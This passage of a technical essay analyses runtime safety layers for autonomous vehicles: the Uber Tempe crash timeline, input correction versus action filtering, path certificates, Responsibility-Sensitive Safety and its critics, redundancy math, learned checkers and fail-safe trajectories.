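False alarms would probably increase less than one might expect, because a phantom obstacle on the safety layer's list is usually missing from the mission layer's, and the reference design already brakes for it. The new rule adds braking for real obstacles that the planner is already handling. With the reference design's wide collision test, the vehicle would brake far more often, because comparing the lists keeps it from stopping for every object the test flags. Braking for obstacles on both lists is practical only with a much narrower test, like the corridor.

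This rule also changes the deer example, because the brakes would stay on after the mission layer listed the deer. That lowers the impact speed but prevents the planner from holding speed when a truck is close behind.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This is the pedestrian crash that Bansal and colleagues' survey summarises as the perception system ignoring her existence. Readers can check that summary against the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

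| Time before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the SUV's lane |
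| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane |

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact. But it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Comparing object lists would almost certainly not have triggered the brakes if the mission layer shared every object it was tracking. The comparison passes if a listed object is in about the right place, and the software had one there throughout. The failure was in the prediction, which the reference design does not check.

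The answer is less clear if the mission layer shared only the objects its planner took into account. According to the NTSB, the software did not treat an unknown object as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the vehicle's path. The woman would have been missing from that shorter list some of the time, and the safety layer might have braked in short bursts, releasing the brakes whenever her label changed back to "vehicle". Even a brief slowdown might have given her time to get across.

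The planner reacted to her with the wrong plan. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking into the car's path from the left. Within 0.3 seconds, the swerve was no longer possible.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to take over in the meantime. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because it reserved hard braking for collisions it could prevent entirely. It sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as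 the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

Uber's braking limits made the bad prediction more dangerous. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s, about the SUV's speed, it needed roughly 42 m to stop. The SUV was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

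Braking regardless of the list might well have saved her. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 28 m from the point of impact when she began to enter its lane, 1.5 seconds before the crash. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, it needed about 27.5 m to stop. That margin is far too small to tell whether it would have stopped in time, but the local police found that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which shortens the distance to 23 m. She was also moving, so a slower SUV would have given her more time to leave the lane. The result depends on how wide the corridor is, because she was only partly inside it 1.5 seconds before the crash.

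Volvo's simulations support this conclusion. The SUV came with an emergency braking system that worked independently of Uber's software, but Uber's software switched it off while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of them and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo made the system and assumed perfect sensors in the simulations, but the result is plausible because she needed so little extra time to get clear.

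Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize their commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, and left the factory braking system on during automated driving. It also removed the one-second suppression and told the NTSB that this had not led to more hard braking from false alarms. That result is encouraging for stricter safety layers, but it comes from a one-mile loop driven at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), after many other software changes.

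### Correcting the inputs instead

Uber also changed its motion prediction software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. In a simulation using the sensor data from the crash, Uber found that the new software, by giving the planner better information, would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, early enough for an ordinary stop. Volvo's system would have braked far later, because it had to wait until a collision was close.

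Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared these two kinds of intervention directly. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a learned policy trained on accurate satellite positions could slow each drone down, hold its speed or speed it up. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the position and speed data so that other drones seemed further away and less of a threat than they were, and counted how often two drones came within 100 m of each other.

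Both kinds of intervention started from the same estimate. Given the largest error they assumed in the navigation data, the filter worked out the most dangerous situation consistent with the readings, with the drones as close together and closing as fast as possible. One filter passed this worst case to the policy as its input and let the policy choose. The other left the input alone and checked the policy's chosen action against a safety score,

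$$h=\lVert r\rVert^2-D^2+\alpha\,(r\cdot v_{\text{rel}}),$$

where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $v_{\text{rel}}$ their relative velocity, $D$ the required 100 m, and $\alpha$ the weight given to closing speed. The filter allowed an action only if it predicted that a positive score would fall by no more than a fifth in the next second. Otherwise it substituted the nearest action that passed.

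Correcting the inputs cut the average number of near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode. Overriding the actions made no measurable difference, except that it made things worse when closing speed was weighted heavily. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the override looking only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. An action that looks bad for the next second may be part of a sequence that works, like the start of a lane change.

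The override was at a greater disadvantage in this comparison than it would be in a car, because the drones could only make small changes of speed and had nothing like an emergency stop. Zongo and Wei had also designed the safety score by hand and added it to a policy trained without it. They caution against concluding that action filters are ineffective in general.

The reference design already brakes for dangerous missed obstacles and passes harmless ones to the mission layer as extra information. But adding an obstacle to that layer's list would not have helped in Tempe, where the woman was already on it. A useful correction would have had to change her predicted movement, for instance by assuming that any unidentified object near the lane might enter it. The drone filter similarly assumed the highest closing speed.

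When the navigation data were accurate, this cautious correction of the inputs raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Each test had 100 episodes, so the increase was from about two near-collisions to eight, and chance may explain part of it. The correction also relies on the policy to respond sensibly to the corrected inputs, and nobody has proved that it will.

Zongo and Wei note that only the action filter offers a guarantee that does not depend on the policy, which may matter to a regulator who demands proof. The guarantee holds only if the drones start with a positive safety score and the filter's prediction for the next second is right. That prediction changes only the drone's own speed and treats the other drones' speeds as constant, although they are adjusting their speeds too. In the tests, near-collisions were about as common with the filter as without it.

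## Checking a proposed path without planning one

The reference design leaves the mission layer's path alone because its safety layer has no planner. However, checking a path does not require a planner, because the check only has to accept or reject the path that the mission layer proposes.

### Why checking is easier than finding

The planner in the earlier example had about 244 million possible manoeuvres for the next three seconds, but a path check examines only the one proposed. If it checks ten points for each second of the path against 50 nearby objects, it computes 1,500 distances, which takes a small program almost no time. Engineers can also replace the planner without changing the check, just as Sha's check that a list is in order works for any sorting program.

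The distances mean little if the vehicle cannot follow the path. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a supervisor that tests this. It receives the path as a series of points, each with a position, speed, acceleration and heading, and compares them with the vehicle's limits. For example, if $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest steering angle and $\ell$ the distance between the axles, the curvature $\kappa$ of the path has to satisfy

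$$|\kappa|\le\frac{\tan\delta_{\max}}{\ell}.$$

A car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and a maximum steering angle of 35° has a minimum turning radius of 4 m. The supervisor's check also fails if no new path arrives within a set time, because the vehicle would otherwise keep following an outdated one.

On an 800 MHz automotive processor, each check took 1.1 milliseconds on average and never more than about 1.2 in 800 checks. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took 1.5 in the worst case. The slower processor suits a safety layer better because its timing is more predictable.

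The supervisor limits that Moller and colleagues list would apparently accept a curve of 4 m radius at 15 m/s, because sideways acceleration affects only a cost score. Driving that curve takes a sideways acceleration of 56 m/s², almost six times that of gravity, which no ordinary tyre can supply.

The supervisor does not yet check for collisions either. The design relies on the mission layer to supply obstacles and their predicted movements, so even with a collision check, it would need a separate check for obstacles the mission layer missed.

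For moving obstacles, a path check can use a prediction of their motion or a worst-case bound on it. Predictions can be wrong, as Uber's were in Tempe. Worst-case bounds are safe but very restrictive. Under the bound in the reference design's collision test, a car could move sideways by the width of a lane in less than a second, so a path check that used this bound would reject almost every path through traffic.

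### Evidence from the planner

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check a path against sensor data without giving the checker a perception system. The mission layer must submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the mission layer can choose which readings to submit but cannot alter or invent any.

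Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when the action is unsafe) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot be all three. Their example is snow, which reflects LiDAR beams. A monitor that counts every reflection as an obstacle brakes on an empty road, and one with a crude filter may miss a motorcycle. A good filter is complicated and therefore hard to verify. In their design the mission layer does the filtering, and the monitor only checks the reflections that remain.

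The reference design keeps its own perception simple and gives up some tolerance, which fits its needless stops in the CARLA tests.

To drive straight on, the mission layer submits rows of LiDAR points. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam on its way there. The monitor tests three things:

- **Distance.** Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread.** The rows cover the full width and height of the space the vehicle will drive through.
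- **Density.** Neighbouring points are no further apart than a set limit.

If an obstacle bigger than the gaps between points stood within the stopping distance, it would have blocked at least one beam, and that beam's point would have been too close. The mission layer can leave out reflections from snowflakes as long as the remaining points are dense enough. If it leaves out the reflections from a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the points and the certificate fails.

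The published size limit seems slightly too small. Suppose the rows are at most 20 cm apart and each point lies within 5 cm of its row's height. Jackson and colleagues add these two distances and conclude that the check rules out any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 25 cm. But all the points in one row could be 5 cm too low and all those in the row above 5 cm too high, leaving a gap of 30 cm. The mistake is easy to correct, but it lies in the step from the monitor's tests to the real road, which the proof of the monitor's code does not cover. The team checked part of that step by computer, but only for points along a single line.

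The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti when the way ahead was clear. When the team made the mission layer wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for branches, the monitor rejected the certificates.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the team proved by hand that it carries out its tests correctly. The code that produces the certificates has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio depends heavily on whether one counts them. The difference would be larger in a real car, whose mission layer would use large neural networks.

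Certified Control and the perception check intervene in different situations:

| Situation | Perception check | Certified Control |
|---|---|---|
| The mission layer misses an obstacle in its path | Brakes | Rejects the action |
| It misses an obstacle beside its path | Brakes if the collision test flags the obstacle | Accepts the action |
| It lists an obstacle and drives into it anyway | Does nothing | Rejects the action |
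| The road is clear but the certificate is faulty | Does nothing | Rejects the action |

The reference design does not handle the case in the third row. Handling it introduces the drawback in the fourth, where a bug in the mission layer can stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is harder to defend when the intervention is itself risky.

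The LiDAR certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall but very thin object that fits between the points. It also ignores movement. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs about 15 m to stop, so the monitor would accept a certificate with an oncoming car 20 m away, even if that car were also travelling at 15 m/s and the two were about to collide.

The vehicle must also locate its lane, so the team designed a second certificate containing a camera image and the lane lines that the mission layer found in it. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching marks in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, but it could also reject correct ones when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the road. Jackson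 and colleagues trust this certificate less than the first because a lane line is a social convention and not a physical barrier.

Certificates require a mission layer that can produce evidence to justify its actions. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't produce this evidence, so engineers would have to add a program that assembles it.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

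Jackson and colleagues suggest that certificates could include the conditions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which do account for movement. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS assumes the worst reasonable behaviour from other drivers rather than the worst physically possible behaviour.

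The simplest rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most. The gap between them has to be at least

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

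The first three terms are the same as in Mitsch and colleagues' test for static safety, with $\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, since the front car keeps moving forward even when it brakes hard.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 7.5 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap is

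$$7.5+0.4+18.2-14.1\approx 12.0\ \text{m}.$$

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 14.8 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 26.0 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 37.2 m |

If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within the response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. RSS calls this the proper response. A rear car that follows it never hits the front car. The gap would have to become unsafe before any collision, and at the moment it first does, it is still exactly long enough for the proper response to work.

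*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. Nobody can check directly whether the vehicle will ever hit the car in front, so the gap rule uses the present gap, which takes one line of arithmetic to compute. The check can also treat each nearby car separately. Each car limits how hard the vehicle may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all.

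*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds RSS into a Simplex design, where the distance condition determines when to switch to the proper response as the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

For approaching cars, the required gap is the sum of both cars' stopping distances, because RSS assumes that both drivers will brake. With the same figures for each car, the gap is 52 m. The inattentive oncoming driver in the earlier example is 60 m ahead, so the rule would initially classify the situation as safe, even though it ends in a crash.

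Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept such outcomes, pointing out that a car boxed in on a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. They aim for a vehicle that never causes a crash, and they prove that no crashes would happen if everyone followed the rules.

### What critics of RSS dispute

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the distance rule. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking. Intel, whose test fleet used RSS, paid for the project.

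For example, suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at only 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives a minimum gap of 14.1 m, but avoiding contact throughout takes 18.6 m. The formula compares only where the cars stop, and the rear car would hit the front car before then. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can, and using the formula with values that break this assumption can give a gap that is too short.

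Choosing the values is a bigger problem. If the front car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8, the rear car hits it at about 6.5 m/s, despite following the rule exactly. Koopman and colleagues note that better tyres or brakes can raise a car's braking power, and that the car behind cannot measure it. The rear car's own braking power is also uncertain, since it depends on brake wear, puddles and the patch of road under each tyre.

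In calculations for a speed of 25 m/s, the required gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each vehicle can brake. The largest gap is for a vehicle on ice behind a car that can stop almost instantly. A vehicle that always kept that gap would be useless, but one that kept a much shorter gap would lose its guarantee on ice.

The proposed remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. Each proof holds with certainty for its category, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has picked the right one.

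Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They want regulators to set the values, because stricter ones make the guarantee hold more often but also make the car drive more timidly. Some of their assumptions are harder to accept than a limit on braking. For example, the vehicle may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not dash into the road, though a child might, so that it doesn't have to crawl past every parked car.

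Jackson and colleagues have a different objection. RSS uses positions and speeds from the car's main perception system, which nobody has verified.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye handles perception errors by using several systems that fail for different reasons. Three systems can decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, by majority vote. But if they have to estimate where the lane runs, all three may give different answers, and then there is no majority.

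Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, therefore replace the vote with an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary proposes an answer, such as a lane position or a path, and the Guardian judges whether it is valid. The vehicle uses the Primary's answer if it is valid and the Fallback's answer otherwise. Mobileye explains that the Fallback, like the Primary, is itself a self-driving system, so this arrangement is a much larger addition than the reference design's safety layer.

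Suppose each of the three fails with probability $\varepsilon$, where a failure of the Guardian means a wrong verdict. The vehicle can survive any single failure:

- If only the Primary fails, the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback supplies a good one.
- If only the Guardian fails, it rejects a good path and the Fallback supplies another good one.
- If only the Fallback fails, the vehicle follows the Primary and never uses the Fallback.

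A bad result needs at least two failures. The Primary and Guardian may both fail, with probability $\varepsilon^2$. The Primary and Fallback may fail while the Guardian works, or the Guardian and Fallback may fail while the Primary works, each with probability $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$. If the failures are independent, the total is

$$\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3\le 3\varepsilon^2.$$

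This is the same as for a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails about once in 333,000 hours.

The result depends on independence. Suppose that 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, such as a shared error in the map. If $\beta$ is that share, the combined probability is about

$$\beta\varepsilon+3(1-\beta)^2\varepsilon^2.$$

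The first term shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it soon dominates.

| Failure rate of each system | Improvement if independent | Improvement with 1% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 333 times | 77 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,333 times | 97 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,333 times | 100 times |

If the systems share 1% of their failures, combining them can make the vehicle at most 100 times as reliable as one of them alone, however good they are.

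The 2017 paper allows for some dependence by assuming that two systems are at most $c$ times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent, which gives a bound of $3c\varepsilon^2$. If 1% of each system's failures have a shared cause, $c$ is roughly 10 when each system fails once in 1,000 hours, but roughly 1,000 when each fails once in 100,000 hours. Because $c$ grows as the systems improve, engineers cannot reuse a value measured on an early version.

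Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving, and proposed to show this with about 100,000 hours of data by testing each system separately. Separate tests can measure how often each system fails, but not how often they fail together. The argument that the failures are independent therefore has to rest on how the sensors work. For example, radar copes with bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. This difference is a good reason to expect few shared failures, but it doesn't show how rare they are.

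*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related arrangement already on the road in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. The system normally follows a path based on all its sensors together. It also computes safety limits from each sensor channel separately and switches to a fallback path if the vehicle violates the limits from two or more channels. A phantom obstacle on a single sensor therefore does not trigger the switch.

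### Checkers that are learned

Path checks have become part of commercial driving software. In simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), a learned planner had 95% fewer collisions after the addition of a layer that checked its planned paths and could switch to a fallback path. The most common reasons for switching included planned paths that left the drivable surface or ran into the predicted position of another road user. With this layer, the vehicle also behaved too passively 29.5% more often.

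Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a separate validation layer in each car that verifies the paths that the car's learned driving model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). NVIDIA pairs its learned driving model, Alpamayo, with rule-based checks from its Halos safety system.

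Engineers can read a rule, test it by itself and sometimes prove that the code implements it. They cannot do this for a large network that judges whether a path is risky, for the same reasons that they cannot prove the planner correct. But they can measure how often the network accepts bad paths in tests, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

How much a learned checker weakens a guarantee depends on how engineers connect it. Suppose the vehicle follows a path $p$ only if a proved rule $R$ and a learned checker $N$ both accept it:

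$$\text{accept}(p)=R(p)\wedge N(p).$$

The learned checker $N$ can only add rejections, so the vehicle never follows a path that the rule $R$ rejects, and everything proved about $R$ still holds. If $N$ can overrule $R$, the proof no longer applies.

Even a low rate of extra rejections would interrupt the drive often. If a planner proposes ten paths a second, a learned checker that wrongly rejects one path in 10,000 would do so about every 17 minutes.

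Waymo's accounts do not specify which parts of its validation layer are fixed rules and which are learned, or how the two combine. The company's central AI model produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one error in the model could produce a bad path and help it pass the check. Neither account gives figures for how often the layer accepts bad paths or rejects good ones, so outsiders cannot estimate how much protection it adds.

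### Checking the rest of the journey

A collision-free path can still make the trip fail, for example by missing the last exit before the destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, by Chieh Tsai and Salim Hariri of the University of Arizona (June 2026), describes a monitor that checks for both problems. A mission consists of checkpoints to visit, a goal, restricted areas to avoid and a limited fuel budget. The monitor predicts the effect of each command several steps ahead and rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission.

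The budget makes this possible because, like the deadlines in Schneider's analysis, it sets a definite point at which the mission fails. A monitor can detect that point and sometimes predict it.

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a motorway simulator by injecting faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs entering a restricted area |
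|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Monitor for mission rules already broken | 44% | 29% |
| Monitor that predicts safety and mission | 73% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it did not check for them. The monitor that checked for broken rules detected faults in 41% of runs, but usually too late to save the mission. Prediction raised the success rate to 52% when it covered one step ahead and to 72% when it covered four. Predicting further ahead brought almost no improvement.

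The injected faults were exactly the kinds the monitor checks for, so the results do not show how it would handle others. In runs without faults, it rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. That test seems to have been very small, since all its success rates are multiples of one sixth.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 unsuccessful runs with the full monitor. In all 30, the monitor had rejected a command and activated the fallback, which slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane but did not prevent the failure. In 24, the vehicle also violated the safety limits for driving. The monitor was late or failed to detect the mission fault in only nine.

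### After the verdict

If a path check accepts a path, the vehicle will not cause a collision on it as long as the obstacle data are correct, other road users stay within the assumed limits and the vehicle can follow the path. The path may still be bad. A car crawling along an empty motorway at 20 km/h satisfies the RSS distance rule, and so does one that stays 12 m behind a slow lorry when the next lane is free. A check could only identify a better path by searching for one.

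When the monitor rejects a path, the vehicle is still moving but has no command to follow. Another component must have a manoeuvre ready that is safer than the rejected path. RSS handles this by defining a safe gap as one from which the proper response still works, so the check fails while braking can still prevent the collision. Certified Control does not tie its check to whether braking would work against traffic from the side. In tests, its monitor commanded a stop whenever it rejected a certificate or received none for 0.8 seconds, wherever the car was.

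The timing of a rejection can therefore matter as much as the decision to reject. In the earlier junction example, a vehicle crossing at 10 m/s would have cleared the other car's lane a second before that car arrived. A cautious check might reject the path because this margin is too small. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle needs 7.7 m to stop, so it stops short of the lane if the check rejects the path 10 m before it, but stops in front of the other car if the rejection comes only 2 m before.

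## Giving the safety layer manoeuvres of its own

The reference design has only one fallback manoeuvre, full braking. Adding steering would give the safety layer more ways to avoid a collision, but the layer would also need more information about the road.

### The safe set

For any manoeuvre $m$, let $S_m$ be the set of states from which it works:

$$S_m=\{x:\ \text{a vehicle that follows } m \text{ from state } x \text{ never collides}\}.$$

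For braking without delay towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, $S_{\text{brake}}$ contains every state in which $d>v^2/(2a)$. At a speed of 15 m/s and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the obstacle must be more than 15 m away.

A safety layer can guarantee that a vehicle will not collide only if it has a manoeuvre that avoids collisions. Suppose it guarantees that a vehicle in state $x$ will not collide, whatever the mission layer commands. If the mission layer commands full throttle towards a wall, the safety layer must send different commands in time, and the motion they produce is a manoeuvre that avoids the collision from $x$. Even a layer that can only brake therefore has a minimal form of control.

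If a safety layer has several manoeuvres, only one of them has to work, so its safe set is the union of the separate sets:

$$S=\bigcup_m S_m.$$

Adding a manoeuvre can enlarge this set but never shrink it. If the safety layer has every manoeuvre the vehicle can physically perform, the union is the maximal safe set $S^*$, which contains every state except the inevitable collision states.

A vehicle that starts in $S$ can stay there indefinitely. If $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows when the vehicle applies command $u$ in state $x$, then

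$$\forall x\in S\ \exists u:\ f(x,u)\in S.$$

Engineers call such a set control-invariant. A safety filter uses this property by letting the mission layer's command through if the next state would be in $S$, and otherwise applying a fallback manoeuvre.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a single fixed backup manoeuvre generally covers only part of $S^*$, which restricts how the vehicle may drive. Computing $S^*$ exactly is rarely possible, because the standard method becomes impractical once the state has about five dimensions, and the position, heading and speed of one car already take up four.

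### Braking or steering

The earlier comparison of stopping and swerving distances put the crossover at about 13 m/s. In general, moving a distance $w$ sideways with acceleration $a_y$ takes $T=\sqrt{2w/a_y}$, so the swerve covers $vT$ of road. That equals the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ when

$$v=2aT=2a\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_y}}.$$

For the same 2 m swerve at 5 m/s², $T$ is 0.89 seconds and the crossover speed is 13.4 m/s. The crossover speed depends heavily on the assumptions.

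| Change | Speed above which steering needs less distance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |
| Steering responds 0.2 s later than the brakes | 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |
| The car must stop moving sideways within the 2 m | 19.0 m/s (68 km/h) |
| A shift of 1 m is enough | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |
| The road gives half the grip for both manoeuvres | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |

The third row matters most in practice. After 0.89 seconds the car has cleared the obstacle, but it is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s. Stopping that movement at the same rate takes another 0.89 seconds and 2 m. The swerve therefore needs 4 m of free width, which is more than a typical lane. If only 2 m are free, the car has to start straightening halfway, and the manoeuvre takes 1.26 seconds.

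Treating braking and steering as alternatives is also a simplification, because a car can do both at once. If the tyres can supply 7.5 m/s² in total, a car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² can still brake at about 5.6 m/s². At 15 m/s, it would clear the obstacle in 11.2 m, compared with 13.4 m for steering alone and 15 m for braking alone. A safety layer that can brake or steer, but not both at once, could not use this shorter manoeuvre.

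### What steering requires

Braking keeps the car roughly on the path it was already following, but a safety layer that steers has to establish that the space it steers into is free.

In the reference design's simulation, the car has 21.09 m in which to respond to an obstacle, so braking can prevent a collision only at speeds up to 17.7 m/s. A swerve with 4 m of free width would work at up to about 23.3 m/s. But at that speed the full swerve covers about 42 m of road, and the LiDAR is certain to detect a sedan only within 21.2 m, so it could miss a second broken-down car in the next lane. The higher limit is therefore safe only if something else guarantees that the next lane is empty.

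Traffic from behind is another danger. Suppose the car changes lanes at a steady 20 m/s in front of a driver approaching at 30 m/s. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s², the gap must be at least 21.7 m, slightly more than the distance at which detection is certain.

The safety layer would also need lane positions or a map, since an oncoming lane and a flat grass verge can both look like free road in LiDAR data. In the reference design, that information would have to come from the mission layer.

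A swerve leaves the car moving at full speed in a different place, so it is safe only if another safe manoeuvre can follow.

### Fail-safe trajectories

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, then at the Technical University of Munich, developed a way to guarantee that a safe manoeuvre is always available. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that traffic situations vary too much to verify in advance, so they verify each planned path during the drive.

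The central idea is a fail-safe trajectory, an escape that ends in a safe state such as a standstill. In each planning cycle:

1. The mission layer proposes a path.
2. The safety layer looks for an escape that starts where the vehicle will be at the end of the cycle.
3. It checks the first stretch of the path and the escape together against every position that other road users could reach.
4. If both are clear, the vehicle drives the first stretch and the safety layer stores the new escape.
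5. If not, the vehicle follows the escape stored in the previous cycle.

A proof by induction shows that this keeps the vehicle safe. Let $O_k(t)$ be the set of all positions other road users might occupy at time $t$, given the measurements available at the start of cycle $k$. The claim is that at the start of every cycle $k$, the vehicle has an escape from its present state that stays clear of $O_k(t)$ at all later times.

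The claim holds at the start if the vehicle is parked in a safe place, because it can stay there. Now suppose it holds at the start of cycle $k$. If the new path and escape pass the check, the vehicle drives the first stretch without a collision and has the new escape at the end. If they fail, the vehicle follows the old escape for one cycle, and the rest of that escape is still available. New measurements can rule out positions for other road users but cannot add any, so

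$$O_{k+1}(t)\subseteq O_k(t),$$

and an escape that was clear before remains clear. The claim therefore holds at the start of cycle $k+1$, and by induction in every later cycle.

Giving the safety layer manoeuvres of its own resolves the junction problem. A vehicle approaching at 10 m/s needs 7.7 m to stop, so until it is 7.7 m from the other lane, its escape is to stop short of that lane. Beyond that point, the only escape left may be to finish crossing, so the safety layer has to verify the crossing before the vehicle gets there. If a later path fails the check, the vehicle follows the stored escape out of the junction instead of stopping in it.

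The proof doesn't depend on how the safety layer finds an escape. A large, unverified program or the mission layer could propose one. If the proposed escape fails the check or arrives too late, the vehicle uses the stored one. Engineers have to verify the check, the storage and the controller that follows the escape. Sha's sorting example uses the same principle.

However, the assumptions are demanding. $O_k(t)$ has to include every road user, so an obstacle missing from the data breaks the proof. The vehicle must also follow its escape accurately.

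The set also depends on what other drivers may do. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Like the RSS guarantee, this one does not cover an oncoming driver who drifts across the centre line.

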